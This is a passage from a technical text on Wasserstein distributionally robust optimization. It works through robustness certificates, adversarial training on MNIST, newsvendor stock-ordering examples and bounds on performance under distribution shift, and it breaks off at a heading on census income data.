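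The certificate can be checked by hand for a logistic model with one input, a weight of 2 and a single training point at a margin of zero. The loss has a smoothness constant of $2^2/4=1$. With a penalty of 1.5 times the squared distance moved, the adversary's best choice is to move the point by about 0.48. This raises the loss from 0.693 to 1.288, and subtracting the penalty of 0.350 leaves a surrogate loss of 0.939. Without the sampling term, the certificate is $0.939+1.5\rho$.

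| Budget $\rho$ | Distance $\sqrt\rho$ | Certificate | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.939 | 0.693 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.014 | 0.942 |
| 0.233 | 0.48 | 1.288 | 1.288 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.439 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.939 | 4.018 |

The two columns agree at a budget of 0.233, which is the squared distance the adversary moves at this penalty. Sinha and colleagues call this budget the achieved robustness. The user chooses the penalty but learns only after training which budget makes the certificate tightest.

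Larger budgets need lower penalties. For a budget of 4, the best penalty in the example is 0.49, just below the threshold of $h/2=0.5$ at which a single peak is no longer assured. This is why the method offers only "small to moderate" robustness. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed surrogate loss is too small, and the supposed certificate can lie below the true worst case. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that for large budgets their method is a heuristic, like competing methods.

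The proof does not cover networks with ReLU units, however large the penalty on perturbations. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and the gradient has no finite smoothness constant. The paper also shows that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for all such networks, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Sinha and colleagues therefore use a smoother activation, the ELU, which replaces a negative number $u$ with $e^u-1$.

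The sampling term is a separate difficulty, because it is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ for a network with $d$ weights and $N$ training examples. With 100,000 weights and 60,000 training images, that is 1.3 before multiplying by constants that depend on the largest possible loss. Sinha and colleagues concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical uses, and they offer a version for distributions near a test sample. Averaging the surrogate loss over held-out examples also reduces the sampling term for a network of any size, as it does for the ordinary loss. With 10,000 examples and a standard deviation of 0.5, an approximate 95% allowance is 0.008.

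### What the experiments measured

In the first experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units to tell whether points in a plane lay inside or outside a circle. About 70% of the points lay inside, and robust training pushed the decision boundary outwards, away from this larger class. The boundary was symmetrical with ELU units but stayed lopsided with ReLU units.

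The second experiment trained a convolutional network with ELU units on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The penalty parameter was 0.37, or 0.04 times the average length of an image vector. The robust method was compared with ERM and three forms of adversarial training, which alters each training image to raise the loss. The fast-gradient method alters the image in one step, and the other two take several. All three used the perturbation size that the robust method achieved. Every network classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. When projected-gradient attacks (repeated steps within a fixed distance of the image) altered the test images, all four adversarial methods did better than ERM, and the robust method did best against small perturbations. In a further comparison, where the methods were trained with larger perturbations, the robust method did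 worse than the other adversarial methods against large perturbations, especially when the attack limited the largest change in any pixel.

They also compared the certificate with the highest loss their own adversary could reach on test data. For the points in the plane, they describe the certificate as "almost tight" near the achieved robustness. They plotted both comparisons, for the plane and for MNIST, but gave no numbers for the gap or the radius and left the sampling term out of the curves. The plots therefore support the duality argument but do not give a complete certificate for either network.

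The third experiment tested an actual change of environment. An agent learned to balance a pole on a cart, with or without an adversary disturbing the state after each move. Sinha and colleagues then altered the physics and recorded how many steps the pole stayed up, up to 400.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
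| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These gains are large, and they occurred under changes that were absent from the agent's training. But they came without a certificate, and the agent was compared only with one that had no protection.

### Can anyone compute the smoothness constant?

For MNIST, Sinha and colleagues relied on a local check instead of a bound on $h$. At their chosen penalty, the inner problem was concave for 98% of the training images. At half that penalty, concavity failed for more than 10%. Computing the curvature at a training image does not rule out a second peak farther away. Errors at even a few images matter because the certificate is an average. If the loss can reach 10, errors in the surrogate loss at 2% of the images could make the certificate too low by up to 0.2.

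*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) objected that the required smoothness constants are "usually unavailable or infinite". In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) bounded the constant for small ELU networks. They trained the networks to classify points from a mixture of normal distributions, moved all the points by the same vector, and compared several certificates using a bounded loss. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous (no better than the largest possible loss) as the shift grew, and it became looser as the networks got wider or deeper.

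Depth has this effect because the usual way of bounding a network's constants multiplies together the largest stretch of each layer. Five layers that can each stretch some direction by a factor of 3 give a bound of 243, even if no input difference is stretched by 3 in every layer.

### The radius in pixels

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with intensities between 0 and 1. Turning one pixel from black to white moves the image by a squared distance of 1, and changing every pixel by 0.1 moves it by a squared distance of 7.84.

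The certificate at the training price is at least $0.37\rho$. Guessing all ten digits with equal probability has a log-loss of $\log10\approx2.30$, so the certificate is worse than guessing once $\rho$ exceeds about 6.25, which corresponds to changing every pixel by 0.09 or switching six pixels from black to white. The limit on $\rho$ is much lower if the user cares about accuracy. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) note in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* that a misclassified example has a log-loss of at least $\log2\approx0.69$. Certifying an error rate below 10% in this way requires a log-loss bound below 0.069, which limits $\rho$ to 0.19 even if the surrogate loss is zero. That allows a change of 0.015 in every pixel, or four of 255 grey levels.

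Squared distance is also large for some harmless changes. If a handwritten 1 is two pixels wide and twenty pixels tall, moving it one pixel to the right turns twenty pixels black and twenty white, which gives a squared distance of 40. When the average squared distance is limited to 6.25, only 16% of the images can move this way. A scanner that shifts every digit by one pixel could therefore take the data outside the ball, unless the source already contains similar digits in both positions.

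### The same calculation after ordinary training

Like the earlier certificates, this one applies to a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) or a penalty on the steepness of the loss, though such a network may have a higher surrogate loss than a robustly trained one.

For a steepness penalty one can bound the difference. Let $g$ be the steepness of the loss at a training point. Ignoring curvature, the adversary gains at most $gt-\gamma t^2$ from a move of length $t$, and the best move gives $g^2/(4\gamma)$. With curvature, the exact gain lies between

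$$\frac{g^2}{4\gamma+2h}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{g^2}{4\gamma-2h}.$$

If $\gamma=5h$, the squared-steepness penalty is within about 11% of the exact gain. If the smoothness bound also covers both networks and both training runs reach their minimum, the penalized network's average surrogate loss exceeds the robust network's by at most about a tenth of the sum of the two networks' penalties. At $\gamma=h$, the exact gain can be twice the penalty, so robust training has more room to do better. The penalty is therefore closest to the robust method when $\gamma$ is large, which is also when the search is easiest to justify.

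Weight decay works less directly. In the logistic example, halving the weight divides $h$ by four, so the calculation stays valid with a transport penalty one quarter as large and can cover larger budgets. But the training loss may rise because the model's predictions become less confident.

Sinha and colleagues tested neither alternative. At the same transport penalty, their adversary moved test images orders of magnitude less for the robust network than for the other four. This suggests that ERM alone would have given a worse certificate, but we can't tell from it how a network trained with a well-chosen steepness penalty would have done.

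### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the rise in the average loss without using a smoothness constant. Its growth function gives, for each distance $t$, the most that the loss can rise when any one training point moves by up to $t$. The certificate is the lowest concave curve (one that never gets steeper) on or above this function. For the order-1 distance, the curve's height at radius $\varepsilon$ bounds the rise in the average loss. This bound holds even if an adversary mixes short and long moves, because the average loss then rises by at most the average of the growth values, and a concave curve at the average distance is at least as high as that average. The loss may have kinks, jumps or unlimited slopes. For example, if it rises by at most $\sqrt t$, it may have no finite Lipschitz constant, but a radius of 0.04 still adds at most 0.2 to the average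 loss.

The bound is loose because it treats every training point like the worst one. Model A from the discussion of error rates had one point at distance 0.1 from the decision boundary and nine at distance 1. At a radius of 0.05, the concave certificate is 50%, while the exact worst-case error rate is 14%. Chu's matching lower bound, which averages over the points, is 9.5%. For deep networks, Chu computes a relaxed version of the certificate layer by layer and reports that it was tighter than Lipschitz bounds in a regression task with real data.

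Le and colleagues return to ReLU networks. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, and the steepest region gives a Lipschitz bound on the order-1 robust loss. They obtain a lower bound by sending a little probability mass far out through a region that extends to infinity. If the steepest region is of this kind and the steepest direction favours a wrong label as much as possible, the two bounds meet. ReLU networks can therefore have exact certificates after all. The illustration is a network with two inputs and eight hidden units, which have up to 256 on–off patterns, and each further unit can double that number. (The paper's similar lower bound for smooth networks can't hold at every radius, because a network with bounded outputs has a bounded loss.)

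Their attacks on larger networks put a low upper limit on the accuracy that some certificates could guarantee. For each dataset, the table gives one image classifier's lowest accuracy under any of the tested attacks. Distance is the largest change in any pixel, and the radius is 8/255 of the intensity range for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Each image within the radius | Order 2 | Order 1 |
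|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

Under the Wasserstein distance of order 1 or 2, the adversary can concentrate its budget on the images that are easiest to push into an error. No valid certificate for the order-1 ball around the CIFAR-10 test images can guarantee this network more than 12.89% accuracy at that radius. Le and colleagues also prove that a model can have a lower worst-case log-loss than another but a far higher worst-case error rate, so ranking two classifiers by their log-loss certificates can put them in the wrong order for worst-case error.

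Another approach builds the bound into the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of work on networks whose layers keep the Lipschitz constant below a known value. If the scores for the labels have a joint constant of 1, the log-loss has a constant of at most $\sqrt2$. A training loss of 0.5 then gives a certificate of 0.64 at an order-1 radius of 0.1, without any inner search or robust training. But such a network can't separate similar images sharply. For two images of different classes at a distance of 2, its average log-loss is at least 0.22. This is the clearest case in deep learning of a constraint on the model providing the guarantee that advocates attribute to Wasserstein DRO.

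The shape of the ball can also make a difference. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to recover an image from blurred or indirect measurements, as in a CT scan. The adversary may change how measurements depend on the true image but not the distribution of the true images. The resulting bound contains a penalty on the Lipschitz constant of the reconstruction network. This bound is less conservative than the ordinary Wasserstein bound when small measurement errors cause only small errors in the image. The physics of the scanner determines which shifts to include, and a generic penalty would not provide that information.

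*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the training budget typically has to be larger than the perturbation the model should withstand on test data. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies transformers that learn a task from examples in their prompt, and its ball contains distributions over tasks rather than over individual data points.

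Software has made robust training much easier than it was in 2017. Vincent, Azizian and colleagues (2026) present *skwdro*, a Python library that converts an ordinary PyTorch training loss into a robust one with a few changed lines. The library replaces the highest value in the inner search with a smoothed maximum over randomly drawn nearby points, as their 2024 preprint explains. If half the points have a value of 0 and half a value of 1, a smoothing strength of 0.1 gives 0.93 instead of 1. A smoothed maximum is never above the true one, so the reported training loss is not an upper bound on the original robust loss. The preprint cites proofs that the smoothed problem has its own statistical guarantees, but anyone who wants a certificate for the original ball has to compute it separately.

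Similar caution applies to the accuracy estimates in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), because they are approximations for small budgets, not bounds.

The certificate that Weber and colleagues proposed in 2022 scales to ImageNet and large language classifiers, because it uses only the mean and variance of a bounded loss. But it replaces the Wasserstein distance with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Hellinger distance compares probabilities outcome by outcome. In the clinic discussed earlier, the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 50%. The Wasserstein distance of that shift is infinite when labels can't change, but its Hellinger distance is only 0.32. For a classifier with a 10% error rate before the shift, the formula gives a bound of 50%, which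 is exactly the error rate after the shift of a classifier that calls everyone healthy. A camera that makes every image very slightly brighter can produce images that never occurred before. That shift is tiny in Wasserstein distance, but its Hellinger distance can be 1, and the certificate then guarantees nothing.

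## Ordering stock after demand has moved

A shop that must order stock before it knows demand faces what operations researchers call the newsvendor problem. There is only one number to choose, so one can work out exactly what robust training changes. In this section $x$ is the order and $z$ the demand. Suppose the shop pays 1 for each unsold unit and 3 for each unit it is short:

$$\ell(x;z)=\max(0,x-z)+3\max(0,z-x).$$

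ERM picks the order with the lowest average cost on past demand. Ordering one more unit costs 1 on days when demand is below the order and saves 3 on the other days, so the best order covers demand on three quarters of the days. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) gives the rule for a finite record, which is to sort the past demands and take the one at that quantile, rounding its position up. For past demands of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the position is 3.75, which rounds up to 4, so ERM orders 40 at an average cost of 18.

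### A certificate that leaves the order alone

Now let an adversary move the past demands within an order-1 ball of radius $\varepsilon$. As with logistic regression, the best $\gamma$ in the dual formula is the steepest slope of the loss. That slope is 3 for every order $x$, because each extra unit of shortage costs the shop 3, so

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x;z)]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x;z_i)+3\varepsilon.$$

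The added $3\varepsilon$ does not depend on $x$, so the best order is still 40 at any radius. A radius of 2 raises the certificate from 18 to 24 without changing the order. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn pointed this out in 2015, crediting Vishal Gupta, and suggested that it could explain why ERM does surprisingly well on new data in such problems.

For logistic regression, the robust problem became ERM with a penalty. Here it adds the same $3\varepsilon$ to the average cost of every order, so a shop that uses ERM places the same order. The shop can get the same guarantee over the ball by adding $3\varepsilon$ to its average cost. A limit on storage space doesn't change this, because the added amount is the same for every order that fits.

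The result depends on what the adversary may do to demand. Suppose demand can never exceed 60. Up to a radius of 2, the adversary can use its whole budget to raise the demand of 50, and the order stays at 40. At a radius of 30, the ball contains both a demand of 0 every day and a demand of 60 every day. The shop then does best to order 45, which costs 45 in either case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a linear program for capped demand. With these costs, a floor at zero doesn't change the order, because the adversary can increase the shop's cost more by raising demand than by lowering it.

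Order 2 changes the order too. Suppose every past demand was 100, and write the cost as $(z-x)+2|z-x|$. If the adversary spreads demand around 100 with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, the worst average cost is

$$100-x+2\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+(x-100)^2},$$

which is lowest at $x=100+0.58\,\varepsilon$. At that order the adversary gains nothing by moving the mean as well, so this is the robust order. For a cost of $h$ per unsold unit and $b$ per unit short, the shop adds $\varepsilon(b-h)/(2\sqrt{hb})$.

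*Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls* (2025) studies a newsvendor with a single past demand and a thin profit margin. At a suitable radius, the order-2 decision was on average close to the best one and earned consistently high revenue, while the order-1 decision did not. With a thin margin, the best order is a low quantile of demand. One past demand is a poor estimate of that quantile, so the benefit comes from correcting for a tiny sample.

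A third restriction requires the adversary to move every day's demand by the same amount, up to $\varepsilon$. If all past demands were 100, the shop then orders $100+\tfrac12\varepsilon$ and limits its cost to $1.5\varepsilon$, half the worst-case cost of ordering 100.

Finally, the shop may let its order depend on features such as the weather. Gao considers orders that are a linear function of the features. The adversary can now disturb the features as well, and the damage depends on the function's weights, so robust training can change those weights.

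### Profit, cost and regret

When the ball does change the order, it can make the order worse, even if the ball contains the target distribution. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, consider a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. They draw 1,000 demands from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and put a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius 10 around the sample. The table compares three orders. The regret column gives each order's largest regret over the ball, where regret is the expected profit lost by not placing the best order for the actual demand distribution.

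| Method | Order | Worst expected profit | Best expected profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Least worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

Robust training raises the worst expected profit by 0.21, but it also raises the largest regret by 2.75. For most normal distributions inside the ball, the ERM order earns more than the robust order. When it earns less, the difference is smaller.

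Whether the robust order is above or below the ERM order also depends on which loss the shop uses. Fiechtner and Blanchet use the negative of profit, so the adversary lowers demand. The shop could instead count a cost of 0.1 for each unsold paper and a lost margin of 1.9 for each missed sale. The two losses differ only by $1.9z$, which the shop cannot influence, so they rank all orders identically under any one demand distribution. But under the second loss the adversary raises demand. If every past demand was 100 and the order-2 radius is 10, the ERM order is 100 under both losses, while the robust order is about 95 under the first and about 121 under the second.

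Regret does not have this defect, because subtracting the cost of the best order cancels the term in $z$. Regret is also the target shortfall, and the criterion here is its worst value over the ball. ERM is hard to beat on worst-case regret for many smooth problems. When estimating a mean under squared error, for example, the shortfall is the squared distance between the estimate and the target mean. The adversary can push the mean equally far either way, so the sample average is the safest estimate. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that, for a Wasserstein distance of order at least 2, ERM minimizes the worst-case regret at every radius if the loss is jointly quadratic in the decision and the data and strictly convex in the decision. For other smooth losses with a single best ERM decision, the decision with the least worst-case regret moves away from ERM more slowly than in proportion to the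 radius, while the Wasserstein DRO decision typically moves in proportion to it. The three orders in the table differ because the newsvendor's loss has a kink.

*Beyond IID* (2022) also judges decisions by worst-case regret, when past data come from distributions within a known distance of the future one. For the newsvendor with costs of 1 and 3, the difference in cost between any two orders changes by at most 4 when demand changes by one unit. With enough data, the ERM order, which involves no robust training, is at least as good as any other on the source distribution. So if the target is at order-1 Wasserstein distance $s$ from the source, the ERM order's expected cost on the target exceeds the best order's by at most $4s$.

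### Three bounds on the target shortfall

Li and colleagues derive target guarantees for ERM, Wasserstein DRO and a newer method, robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023. In robust satisficing the user sets a limit on the average training loss, a tolerance $t$ above the lowest achievable one, in place of a radius. The method then looks for the decision with the smallest $k$ such that

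$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x;z)]\le\text{limit}+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q.$$

The number $k$, the fragility, measures how fast the loss can rise above the limit as the data move away from the sample.

This method is closer to ordinary regularization than it looks. For a convex loss on an unbounded space, $k$ cannot be lower than the Lipschitz constant, so the method minimizes the Lipschitz constant subject to a cap on the training loss. For logistic regression with fixed labels, it picks the weights with the smallest norm whose training loss is within the cap. For the newsvendor with no upper bound on demand, $k$ is 3 for every order whose average cost is within the cap, so the method cannot choose among them.

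The three bounds need a bounded data space of diameter $D$, losses between 0 and $M$, and a constant $L$ that is a Lipschitz constant for every allowed decision. Let $J_S$ and $J_T$ be the lowest achievable expected losses under source and target, and $s$ the order-1 distance between the two distributions. With high probability,

$$\text{shortfall}\le\text{shift term}+\text{price of robustness}+(J_S-J_T)+\text{sampling error}.$$

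| Method | Shift term | Price of robustness | Main sampling terms, times $1/\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $Ls$ | 0 | $24C$ |
| Wasserstein DRO | $L\max(s-\varepsilon,0)$ | $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ | $48C+72LD$ |
| Robust satisficing | $ks$ | $t$ | $48C+48LD$ |

$C$ measures the complexity of the set of decisions, and each method has a further sampling term that depends on $M$. $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ is how much the loss of the best source decision can rise within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the source.

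For ERM, the shift term is the plain Lipschitz bound. With Wasserstein DRO, the term counts only the part of the distance to the target that lies outside the ball. Li and colleagues present this as the first target bound that shows the trade-off in choosing the radius, since a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the shift term but raises $\Lambda_\varepsilon$. Robust satisficing leaves the distance unchanged and lowers the rate from $L$ to $k$, but it raises the training loss.

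The difference $J_S-J_T$ corrects for the target being an easier or harder problem than the source. It does not depend on the decision chosen, so it is the same for all three methods.

The sampling terms fall at the rate $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, as in the best source guarantees, but the constants are large. No shift can exceed the diameter $D$, so ERM's shift term is at most $LD$. The robust bound includes a term $72LD/\sqrt N$, which is larger than $LD$ until the sample reaches 5,184 examples. The large constant probably reflects the proof more than the method, but because of it the bounds cannot show an advantage for Wasserstein DRO over ERM in small samples.

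### One data point

Li and colleagues illustrate the bounds with an example that has no sampling error. All source data lie at $z=1$, the decision $x$ is between 0 and 1, and the loss is $|1-xz|$. ERM gives $x=1$, which has zero loss on the source data. The loss's steepest slope in $z$ is $x$, so $L=1$.

The adversary does best to lower $z$, and the robust loss is

$$(1-x)+\varepsilon x=1-(1-\varepsilon)x.$$

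For any radius below 1 this falls as $x$ rises, so the robust decision is also $x=1$. Wasserstein DRO and ERM then have the same loss under every target. Their bounds differ, though. Here $\Lambda_\varepsilon=\varepsilon$, and the robust bound, leaving out the common term $J_S-J_T$, is

$$\max(s-\varepsilon,0)+\varepsilon=\max(s,\varepsilon).$$

ERM's bound is $s$. The robust bound is also $s$ when the ball does not reach beyond the target and is higher otherwise, so it never improves on ERM's. When the radius exceeds 1, robust training sets $x=0$ regardless of the data.

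Robust satisficing with tolerance $t$ chooses $x=1-t$, which has fragility $1-t$ and a bound of $(1-t)s+t$. The bound is below $s$ whenever the shift $s$ is larger than 1. In the next table, $t=0.6$, the radius is 0.5, and all the target data are at a single point.

| Target | Shift | Loss, ERM and DRO | Loss, satisficing | Bound, ERM | Bound, DRO | Bound, satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
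| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

The satisficing decision of 0.4 does much better under the large shifts, but ordinary regularization can find it too. Adding a penalty of $1.25x^2$ to the training loss gives exactly $x=0.4$, so the losses and the bound are the same.

### When the robust bound is lower

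Leaving out the sampling error, one can read off the table of bounds when Wasserstein DRO has the lower one. The robust bound saves $L\min(\varepsilon,s)$ on the shift term and costs $\Lambda_\varepsilon$, so it is lower if and only if

$$\Lambda_\varepsilon<L\min(\varepsilon,s).$$

$L$ is the steepest slope among all allowed decisions, while $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ involves only the best source decision. If that decision is much less steep than the steepest one allowed, the condition holds for large enough shifts. Suppose the steepest decision has a slope of 3, the best source decision has a slope of 1, the shift is 2 and the radius is 1. ERM's bound is then 3·2 = 6, and the robust bound is at most 3·1 + 1 = 4.

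The robust bound is lower here because the bound for ERM was computed for a decision that ERM doesn't make. With plenty of data, ERM finds the best source decision (if there is only one), whose slope gives a bound of 1·2 = 2. More generally, that decision's expected loss under a target at distance $s$ is at most $J_S+\Lambda_s$. Increasing the radius from $\varepsilon$ to $s$ raises $\Lambda$ by at most $L(s-\varepsilon)$, so in large samples this bound for ERM is no higher than the robust bound at any radius. The two bounds are equal at the ideal radius $\varepsilon=s$.

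This is because Li and colleagues' proof bounds the robust loss of the robust decision by that of the best source decision, so the bound cannot show any improvement on the source decision. The robust decision may still perform much better under the actual target. Comparing the two upper bounds is weak evidence of which method performs better, and the paper's simulations are more informative.

### Knowing the size or the direction of a shift

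Li and colleagues set the radius and the satisficing limit by assuming that the user knows either the size or the direction of the shift.

If the user knows the size $s$ of the shift, the natural radius is $s$. The ball around the source then contains the target, and the robust shift term is zero. For robust satisficing, the authors set the limit at the ERM decision's worst loss over the same ball. The two methods then have the same price of robustness, up to sampling error, but satisficing still has its shift term $ks$, so the comparison favours Wasserstein DRO.

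If the user knows the direction of the shift and guesses only its size, Wasserstein DRO must still protect against every direction at the guessed distance. Satisficing can instead set its limit to the ERM decision's loss under the guessed target distribution, so it has the lower price of robustness. It also has the lower shift term if the guess is low enough, which means at most half the true size when the fragility is half of $L$. Once the guess reaches the true size, Wasserstein DRO has the lower shift term, and it is open which method has the better overall bound. If the known direction is the worst possible one, the theory again favours Wasserstein DRO, except when the guess is far too low.

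The first simulation is a newsvendor problem with two products. Demand for each is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 2, with a correlation of 0.3. An unsold unit costs 1 for either product, and a missing unit costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The shop can store 105 units. An unrestricted order-1 adversary would leave the ERM order unchanged, so Li and colleagues let their adversary move only the two means, by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The standard deviations and the correlation stay fixed. The robust method therefore starts from the correct assumption that the shift will be in the means.

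The experiment used 500 random directions for each size of shift, and both robust methods were given the true size. Wasserstein DRO had a lower target cost than satisficing overall, and its advantage over ERM grew with the size of the shift, though not in every direction. Satisficing did worse than ERM overall.

A version without random noise shows where the gain comes from. With a radius of 16, the robust order is about 47.9 units of product 1 and 57.1 of product 2, while ERM orders 50 of each. The table gives the costs after a shift of 16.

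| Shift in demand | ERM order | Robust order |
|---|---|---|
| Product 2 up | 80 | 50.8 |
| Product 1 up | 48 | 61.5 |
| Product 2 down | 16 | 29.5 |
| Product 1 down | 16 | 21.0 |
| Average over all directions | 50.9 | 42.1 |
| Worst direction | 93.3 | 64.1 |

The robust order moves storage space to the product whose shortages are expensive. This loses money in three of the four simple directions, but not in the first, which matters most. Both the average cost and the worst cost are lower than under ERM, and the restriction on the adversary makes this improvement possible.

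But ordinary training can use the same knowledge. If the shop adds shifts of length 16 in random directions to its demand data and runs ERM with the same storage limit, it orders about 48.1 and 56.9 units. Its worst cost is 64.5, compared with 64.1 for the robust method. Li and colleagues compare their robust methods only with ERM on the unaltered data.

For known directions, they fixed the true shift at 16 and tried guesses from one third to four times that size. Demand rose mainly for product 2 in 50 of the directions and mainly for product 1 in the other 50. When product 2's demand rose and the guess was far too low, both robust methods improved on ERM, and satisficing could be the better of the two. When the guess was too high, Wasserstein DRO did better than satisficing. When product 1's demand rose, the extra protection was for the wrong product. Satisficing got worse quickly as the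 guess increased, and Wasserstein DRO also fell behind ERM at large guesses.

### Ten stores

The second simulation has ten stores, each with room for 40 units. Demand at each store has a mean of 20 and a variance of 50 (a standard deviation of about 7). The company stocks the stores in advance at a cost of 5, 10 or 20 per unit. After seeing demand, it can move stock between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. The true shift in demand has length 4, in a random direction that lowers no store's demand. If it is spread evenly, demand rises by only 1.3 units per store. Li and colleagues give both robust methods the direction of the shift, vary the guessed length, and measure the cost on 1,000 new demand records.

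When the guess was too low, both robust methods generally cost less than ERM, and satisficing did best if the guess was much too low. When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of advance stock. At 5 per unit, Wasserstein DRO filled the stores and cost much more than both ERM and satisficing. At 20 per unit, its orders were more cautious and it could cost less than satisficing. The 95th percentile of cost was mostly lower for satisficing at all three prices. Nearly all the savings came from fewer emergency orders, since transport between stores cost little. Repeating the experiment with a true shift of 3 gave broadly the same results.

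The experiment does not isolate why the robust stocking plan changes here. The Wasserstein distance measures the total change in demand across stores. One more unit of demand costs the company at most 30, and exactly 30 once all stock has run out. If demand had no upper limit and the company could react optimally, the robust problem would therefore add $30\varepsilon$ to the cost of every plan, just as it added $3\varepsilon$ for the single shop, and the ERM plan would remain the best. The changes must come from limits on demand or from the approximation that makes the problem solvable, which restricts the company's reactions to linear rules, so it is hard to attribute them to the Wasserstein ball itself.

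A company that knows the direction of the shift could use a simpler method: add the guessed increase to its past demand records and run ERM on the result. Neither simulation includes this method, which would use the same guess without protecting against shifts in all the other directions.

### Learning the center and the radius

A shop may not know the size or direction of a shift in demand, but it may have records from many similar products or periods. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) uses such records to learn the ball. One model predicts the demand distribution at the ball's center, and a second predicts the radius from features of the sample. A conformal step then measures how far the predicted radius fell short of the true distance from the center on separate calibration tasks, and increases the radius enough to cover the shortfall in, say, 95%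 of them. If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks (roughly, drawn in the same way), the ball contains the new task's true distribution with at least 95% probability.

Guo tested this on 25,000 newsvendor tasks with an overage cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 4. The tasks covered five kinds of demand distribution and samples of 20 to 500 records.

| Center and radius | Ball contains the truth | Average radius | Average regret |
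|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Learned center, learned radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Learned center, conformal radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Learned center, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The learned balls contain the true distribution more often than the bootstrap ball, but their regret is nearly twice as high. The three learned-center methods have the same regret because they place the same orders. As before, when demand is unlimited and the Wasserstein distance has order 1, the radius only adds a constant to the cost, and Guo calls the tie "structural rather than a solver artifact". The extra regret therefore comes entirely from the learned center, which was a worse basis for ordering than the raw sample. The pooled rate was 95.5%, but it ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand type and sample size.

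In portfolio choice the radius can affect the decision, but calibrating it better didn't help. On 4,000 simulated tasks, the conformal correction raised the share of balls containing the true distribution from 80.9% to 95.3%, according to an approximate measure of the distance. A bootstrap radius around the sample gave practically the same regret, although none of its balls contained the true distribution by that measure. In a test on real returns from 2007 to 2025, the uncertainty intervals of the leading methods overlapped. The conformal method could not produce a finite radius in the main test, because it had 12 calibration periods and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19.

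Guo also tested the method under shift, using a ball whose center depends on observed conditions. This ball contained the true distribution in 70.3% of tasks and had higher regret than a ball centered on the plain sample, which contained it in 88.8%. Its coverage was 94.7% when the new conditions lay within the range of the training data. Coverage fell to 76.2% for conditions above that range and to 19.4% when the prediction model had the wrong form. The conformal guarantee does not apply in these cases, because tasks of a new kind are not exchangeable with the old ones.

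The radius did adapt when data kept arriving after the shift. In a simulation of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change, a ball with a fixed calibration contained the truth at 59% of the steps. A controller that widens the ball after each miss raised this to 95%, but took 123 observations to recover from the change.

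## Predicting income in another place: natural shifts in tabular data

In the stock-ordering experiments, the researchers designed most of the shifts themselves, so they could set up the robust methods with a rough idea of what was coming. The differences between California and Puerto Rico arose naturally. The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey records age, schooling, occupation and income in the same format in both places, so a model can learn from one and make predictions in the other. A common task is predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

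### A benchmark of 172 shifts

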